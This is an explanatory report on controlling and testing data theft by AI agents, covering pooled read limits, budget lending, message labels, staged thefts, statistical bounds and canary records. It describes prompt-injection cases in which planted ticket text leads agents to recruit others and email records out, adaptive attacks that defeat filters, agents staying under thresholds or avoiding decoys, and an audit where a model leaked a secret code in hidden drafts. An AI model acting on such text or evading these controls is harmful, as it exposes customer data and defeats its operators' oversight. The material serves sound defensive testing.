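A data store that anyone can join therefore needs limits on groups of linked accounts. It can also make new accounts share an allowance. If all accounts less than 30 days old could together read only 5,000 records a day, opening more of them wouldn't give a thief any more data, and copying 2,000,000 records through new accounts would take at least 400 days. But a thief could use up the shared allowance and lock out honest new users, so the operator would need a way to verify those users and give them separate allowances. The invented company has less of a problem, since it creates an account only when it hires someone.

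### One agent reads and another sends

A group of agents can divide a leak between them. One agent reads a customer's record and passes it to a second agent, which emails it to an outsider. A separate check on each agent finds nothing wrong, because the first has sent nothing outside the company and the second has never queried the database.

Agents in Now Assist, the AI product of the business software company ServiceNow, can find one another and share work. Aaron Costello, a security researcher then at AppOmni, showed that text planted in a support ticket could lead an agent with a harmless job to recruit more powerful ones, which could copy records or email them outside the company. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the agents ran by default with the permissions of the user who had started the task, not those of the person who had planted the text. Costello ran the tests with ServiceNow's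 protection against prompt injection switched on.

ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident report.

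AppOmni, which sells software to monitor such agents, recommends that users approve each action taken by a tool that can change records or send email. It also recommends separate teams of agents, each with only the agents a specific task needs. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem completely, but acknowledged that such approval would undercut the automation.

The operator should treat all the agents working on a task as one session for read limits and outbound checks, with a shared read meter and a shared register of protected values. When the second agent tries to send the email, the outbound check can then find the record that the first agent read.

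Separate leakage limits for each agent can allow a much larger leak from the group. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that work in a chain, each passing its output to the next. Each agent has its own private data, unrelated to the others', and its output may reveal at most ε bits about that data. For N agents, they prove this bound:

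information in the final output about all the private data ≤ (2^N − 1) × ε

With a limit of one bit per agent, the upper bound on the total leak is 15 bits for a chain of four agents and 1,023 bits for a chain of ten. The first of four agents accounts for eight of the 15 bits, because each of the three later agents can double the first agent's contribution. The actual leak can be much smaller than the bound. In the paper's experiments, leakage also increased with the length of the chain.

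### Lending a budget to other agents

An agent that can start other agents could also get around its read limit by giving them the work. Suppose a session has read 300 of the 900 records it is allowed and then starts ten agents. If each received a new limit of 900, they could read another 9,000 records. The session should instead share its remaining 600 with them, for example by lending 50 to each and keeping 100.

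L3M uses this rule for model calls. A parent agent lends part of its budget to its children, and the software refuses any loan larger than the amount the parent has left. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent. Eisenach and colleagues prove that, after a successful batch of loans:

sum of the children's limits + the parent's remaining budget ≤ the parent's limit

The proof covers only one batch of loans, so later loans and repayments would need another proof. An operator would also have to change the unit from model calls to records.

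*Agent Contracts* (2026) applies the same principle to budgets such as computing time and the amount of text models process. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) extends the bound to a whole tree of agents, including retries, under stated assumptions. Its software checks the planned budgets before the first model call. Zhu and Wang point out that Agent Contracts checks use only between actions, so one call can exceed the budget before the software measures the call's size. A read meter can avoid this by counting a query's result before releasing it.

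Lost messages can still let agents exceed the total limit. Suppose a parent agent lends a child agent an allowance of 200 records, and the child sends a query but receives no reply. After a timeout, the parent assumes the query failed, takes the allowance back and lends it to another child. If the first query then finishes, the two children can read 400 records on an allowance of 200.

Zhu and Wang's design prevents this by counting the first query against the allowance until the software has proof of what happened, however long that takes. The records that are available, in transit between agents, reserved, uncertain, used or written off must always add up to the number originally issued. If nobody can find out what happened to a query, its share of the allowance is lost for good, so legitimate work may stop early. The proofs require every query to pass through a trusted gateway. Zhu and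 Wang tested the design with simulated crashes, but not in a live company system.

Lending limits only agents that share a parent. If fifty employees use agents, each employee's agents have a separate parent, so the company still needs the pooled count.

### Passing labels with every message

A budget limits how much a group reads, but it doesn't show the sending agent which data came from a protected source. In the unimplemented part of L3M's design, every message carries sensitivity labels. If an agent that has read payroll data messages another agent, the second agent also receives the payroll label, even if the message rewords the data.

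Counting messages between agents also corrects the bound on how much data an agent could have leaked, which is the smaller of the amounts it has read and sent. Suppose one agent reads a 500-byte record and passes it to another, which emails it outside. If the software counts only database reads and outside messages, the first agent has read 500 bytes and sent none, while the second has read none and sent 500. The bound is then zero for each agent, although 500 bytes have left. If the software also counts the message between them as sent by the first and read by the second, the bound is 500 bytes for each.

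The design avoids counting the same data twice when a child agent reports back. Suppose a parent gives its child 100 bytes of payroll data, and the child reads another 400 and returns a 1,000-byte report. The design adds only 400 bytes to the parent's payroll total, because the report can't contain more new payroll data than the child read for itself.

Agents can also pass data through files. The design records each file's labels and the maximum amount of protected data it contains, and links this record to a hash of the file's contents. If another agent opens the file unchanged, the software adds that amount to the second agent's totals. If the file has changed, the hash no longer matches, and the software counts the whole file under the most restrictive label.

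Labels can build up until they block useful work, as in the surname search that matched ten customers. A coordinating agent that receives messages from the payroll, customer service and legal agents would hold all three sets of labels. Small, separate teams reduce this problem. Passing a fixed choice instead of free text also helps when the next agent needs only a simple answer.

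## Testing the control and keeping it working

An operator can test these controls in five steps. The operator lists every path by which data enter and leave the agent, replays past sessions with the limits recorded but not enforced, stages thefts of fake data, enforces the limits, and reviews them regularly. The order matters because a staged theft proves little if the agent can also read data through an unmetered tool.

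### Listing the paths

The list should include exits that people rarely think of, such as the agent's long-term memory and its log of tool calls. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) counts both as channels through which data can leak. The log stores the details of each call without removing credentials. If a user later asks the agent to check recent logs for a fault, the agent reads those credentials and can repeat them in its reply.

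To check a path in, a tester can read a known number of fake records and see whether the read meter rises by that number. If an export of 500 records raises the meter by one, the meter is counting calls instead of records. To check a path out, the tester sends a fake record that the session has just read and sees whether the outbound check finds it.

Comparing the tool servers' count of records read with the database's own count can reveal paths missing from the list. If the invented company's tool servers count 118,000 records on a day when the database logs 125,000, something has read 7,000 records without going through a tool server.

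An audit by Yuan and colleagues shows why testers have to inspect more than the agent's answers. They tested different designs with questions about a secret six-digit code. In one design, a small local model drafted text for a cloud model to check. None of the 48 answers contained the code, but in five sessions the local model had sent all six digits to the cloud in drafts that the cloud model rejected.

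### Replaying past sessions

In a replay, the software applies the proposed limits to recorded sessions and marks the ones it would have interrupted. *LEANGUARD* (2026) did this with rules about which tool calls an agent may make. It replayed sessions that had run without a guard and found that at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the sessions, had already changed data. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on live traffic at Uber. The software first observes requests without blocking any, and the company adds to its specification the legitimate requests that the first version missed.

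A replay doesn't show which interruptions would have been false stops, so a person has to check. With a limit of 180 records, the invented company would have about 1,000 marked sessions after 20 working days, and checking a random sample of 100 would give a first estimate of how many were false stops. False alarms can be very common. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that catch most attacks in recorded sessions but also raise an alarm in 29.3% of harmless ones. The company's limit of 180 would interrupt about 1% of sessions, and its limit of 900 about 0.1%.

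A recorded session also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the operator should rerun some harmless tasks with the limits on. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

### Staging thefts on fake data

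Nothing real should be able to leak during a test. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes suitable precautions: testers invent a secret that unlocks nothing, use tools that only record what the agent asks them to do, and test live products only through their own account. A fake database should be as large as the real one, because an agent can't reach a limit of 900 records in a table of 500.

Testers should run each attempted theft with the controls off as well as on, because an attempt can fail for reasons other than the controls. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had AI agents attack a mock records service. In one test, all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so their failure is little evidence that the defence works. The evidence is clearer from a more controlled test, in which the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions without defences and in none of the 20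 with them.

The results should include four measures:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Records lost before the stop | Different records the thief obtained, as an average and in the worst run |
| False stops per 1,000 sessions | Legitimate sessions the control interrupted |
| Time to detection | Time from the first stolen record until a person sees the alert |
| Share of confirmations refused | Staged harmful requests that approvers turned down |

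The last measure uses staged requests because an approver's overall refusal rate depends on how many real requests are harmful. *Silent Egress* offers two further measures for leaks that the software stops partway through: the share of runs in which any sensitive data appear in the first k outgoing requests, and the share in which every piece of the secret gets through.

The operator should calculate the expected results before the test. At the invented company, they would be:

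| Staged theft | Control tested | Expected loss | Average time to an alarm or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session requests the whole table | Hard limit of 900 | At most 900 records | Immediate |
| One account takes 100 extra records a day | Cumulative sum | About 2,900 records | 29 days |
| 250 accounts each take 50 extra records a day | Pooled alarm at 134,500 | About 15,000 records | 1.2 days |
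| The same theft, with a higher threshold to allow for busy days | Pooled alarm at 162,500 | About 550,000 records | 44 days |

The last two rows differ only in how much the company's total reading varies from day to day, so the operator has to test against its own traffic. In the last case, the cumulative sums for individual accounts would help, because after the first few weeks they would together raise about three alarms a day instead of one every three days. The test should show whether the staff notice that increase.

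The operator can test whether the detectors would catch a slow, month-long theft by adding 100 fake reads a day to a copy of old logs and running the detectors over it, which takes minutes. Repeating the test with different accounts and starting dates shows the worst cases as well as the average.

### What a clean result proves

A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If each run leaks with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

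upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Yuan and colleagues' audit with the six-digit code, their own design never exposed the code outside the answer in 48 sessions, and they report an upper bound of 6.1% on the leak rate. At that rate, an attacker who hijacked 50 sessions would get about three leaks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a leak, and a single leak among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

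The same calculation applies to people. If approvers refuse all 20 staged requests, they might still approve up to 13.9% of such requests.

A hard limit needs fewer test runs because it is ordinary software that gives the same result each time. If the limit is 900 records, tests at 899, 900 and 901 reveal more than thousands of random sessions. Testers should also send two queries at once. If a session has read 500 records and two queries for 400 each check the meter before either updates it, both pass and the session reads 1,300. The parts that depend on a language model, such as whether a checker recognises a paraphrase, need many runs.

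### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

The upper bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Running one attack 3,000 times gives a precise result for that attack, but a real attacker can change the wording until something works.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences using software in which a language model revises a planted instruction after learning only whether the previous versions succeeded. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent, which checks the agent's actions against a policy, did the same against revised attacks. Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague, so tests should include vague requests such as "deal with this email".

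Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the highest query limit tested. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the attackers had.

A defence can also do well on one set of attacks and badly on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of the planted instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. It wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases in the curated set and 10% in AgentDojo.

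An agent can't get past a hard read limit by rewording, because the meter measures only how much data is read. It can still adapt by changing the amount it reads, so testers should assume that a data thief knows every threshold and stays just below it.

### What existing benchmarks measure

*AgentDojo* (2024) places an agent in a simulated workplace and plants instructions in the material it reads. Version 1.2.1 combines user tasks and planted tasks into 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The benchmark reports the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. These figures don't measure how much data the agent took.

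Its successors have not filled this gap. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for tasks that are too simple and don't change as the agent works, and for leaving out third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. It does not list volume as a drawback. *Heads of Security* (2026) notes that WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, measures only whether an attack succeeds. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on yes-or-no criteria.

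Some privacy benchmarks come closer because they examine what an agent reads. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,182 harmless tasks and checked whether they read personal data the task didn't need. The models did so in 6.77% to 51.95% of cases. But each case is also scored yes or no, so reading one unnecessary record counts the same as reading 40,000.

*OverAct* (2026) found an average of about 0.7 unnecessary tool calls per task, and *ToolMinimize* (2026) found 5.88 sensitive items per call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. These are small amounts, and neither figure shows what happens when one call returns a whole table.

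*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a benchmark that scores an investigator's estimate of how much data was stolen. It accepts any answer within 10 gigabytes of the true amount. The fictional company's whole customer table is one gigabyte, so even if a thief copied all of it, an investigator could answer that nothing was taken and still get full marks.

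*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, lists returning too many rows among the main risks in business analytics. It also finds that no benchmark follows an agent's data through databases, document search, tools, memory and other agents under one stated policy. Until such a benchmark exists, an operator can add a full-size fake table and a read meter to an existing test environment.

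### Canary records

A canary record is a fake record planted in a data store, which no legitimate task has reason to read or send. Canaries keep testing for theft after the operator has switched the limits on. If a table of N records includes K canaries and a thief takes n different records at random, then:

chance of taking at least one canary ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Suppose the invented company plants 200 canaries among its 2,000,000 records:

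| Different records taken | Chance of taking a canary |
|---|---|
| 900 | 9% |
| 6,900 | 50% |
| 18,000 | 84% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The chance of hitting a canary is the same whether the thief takes the records in one session or spreads them over many days and accounts, so canaries are particularly useful against distributed extraction. If 250 accounts together take 12,500 extra records a day, the chance of hitting a canary on the first day is about 71%, however busy the company is. A single account taking 100 a day would hit its first canary after about 100 days on average, so the cumulative-sum test is faster in that case.

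Canaries cause false alarms when legitimate work reads them. If the company's normal 125,000 reads a day were random, they would include about 12 canaries. Giving the fake customers names that staff are unlikely to search for reduces false alarms, but a thief could filter out names that are too odd. Backups and whole-table reports will read every canary, so for those jobs the alarm should depend on where the data go.

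A thief who picks records by name may never touch a canary. For example, the salesman who copies customers he already knows will take only real records, however many canaries there are. To catch a thief who browses the 700 most valuable customers, the company could add 70 canaries that resemble them. A thief who took 25 of those 770 records at random would have about a 91% chance of taking at least one canary.

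Chauhan and Revankar use the same idea for passwords and keys. Their software learns which characters tend to follow one another in real credentials and generates fakes with similar patterns. It then uses harmless outputs to set the detector's threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. If an agent can see m real credentials and k fake ones, and an attacker picks one at random, then:

chance of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − miss rate)

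With one real key, four fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detecting an attacker who tries one key at random is 79%. With ten fakes, it is 90%. These figures apply only if the attacker can't tell the fakes from the real key. If nearby text identifies the real one, the chance can fall to zero. In a wider test of single-step attacks, the canary detector on its own caught only 30% of the attacks, although it raised no false alarms.

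AI attackers may also learn to avoid canaries. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which prompting made agents good at spotting decoy systems. Ghifiardi found that a canary's placement affects whether an agent uses it. In two sessions, an agent ignored every decoy because it had already found a real key. When a canary key replaced the real one, the agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions. But removing the real key without adding a canary also stopped all 20 thefts, so the canary helped detect the attacker but prevented no further thefts.

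In another of these tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one and lost access. A canary alert should therefore trigger a reversible response, such as the 15-minute block Ghifiardi used.

### Enforcing the limits and checking for decay

The operator can enforce the hard limits first, because they interrupt few people, and then add the soft limits. From then on, changes to the agent, its tools or the limits can weaken the control without anyone noticing.

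A check that stops working may "fail open" and let reads through, as Arcjet's direct check can. Arcjet's ready-made connections to two popular agent frameworks instead refuse the read by default. To test for this, the operator should switch off the read meter and confirm that large reads stop.

If the tool refused every read whenever the meter failed, each failure would interrupt work. If the meter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about five of the company's 5,000 daily sessions would be affected. As a compromise, the tool can still allow single-record lookups during a failure and refuse anything larger.

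Pal and colleagues note that companies frequently change the instructions, tools and data sources of agents in use. A new tool might read the database without a meter, but the daily comparison between the tool servers' count and the database's count will reveal it. The control also needs another test when the model changes, because across the ten models in the PrivacyPeek study, those that completed more tasks tended to read more unnecessary data.

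A company can gradually loosen its limits by responding to complaints. If it raises its daily limit of 2,000 records by 20% after each of four complaints, the limit reaches about 4,150. Over the five days the company expects a theft to go unnoticed, one principal could then take about 20,700 records, about twice the loss the company had agreed to accept. Each increase should have a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

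Some complaints come from false stops that recur. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a guard on programming agents that blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and did so again weeks later. Saving each false stop as a test case and replaying it after every change would show whether the problem had come back.

If approvers accept every real confirmation request for weeks, staging a harmful one every week or two helps show whether they still read the requests.

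### Evidence from companies

No company appears to have published field measurements of how often read limits on deployed agents interrupt honest work or how much theft they prevent.

The closest published example is Meta (2025), which uses AI agents to help employees get access to its data warehouse. Each employee has a data-access budget for early exploration of a table, based on how much data they typically use. The budget refills daily, and Meta calls it the "first line of defense". Meta also tests the whole access system every day on past requests, but it has not published the budget sizes or the test results.

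*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) reports that agents that turn questions into database queries frequently limit each query to, for example, 10,000 or 20,000 rows to avoid accidentally large results. Copying the invented company's table would take 200 queries at 10,000 rows each, or 100 at 20,000. The paper doesn't test whether these limits prevent theft.

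Field data on other kinds of guard come from small samples. In 74 sessions recorded in September and October 2026, the guard in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders. Companies that already run read limits could publish similar counts, such as false stops per 1,000 sessions at each limit, without revealing customer data.
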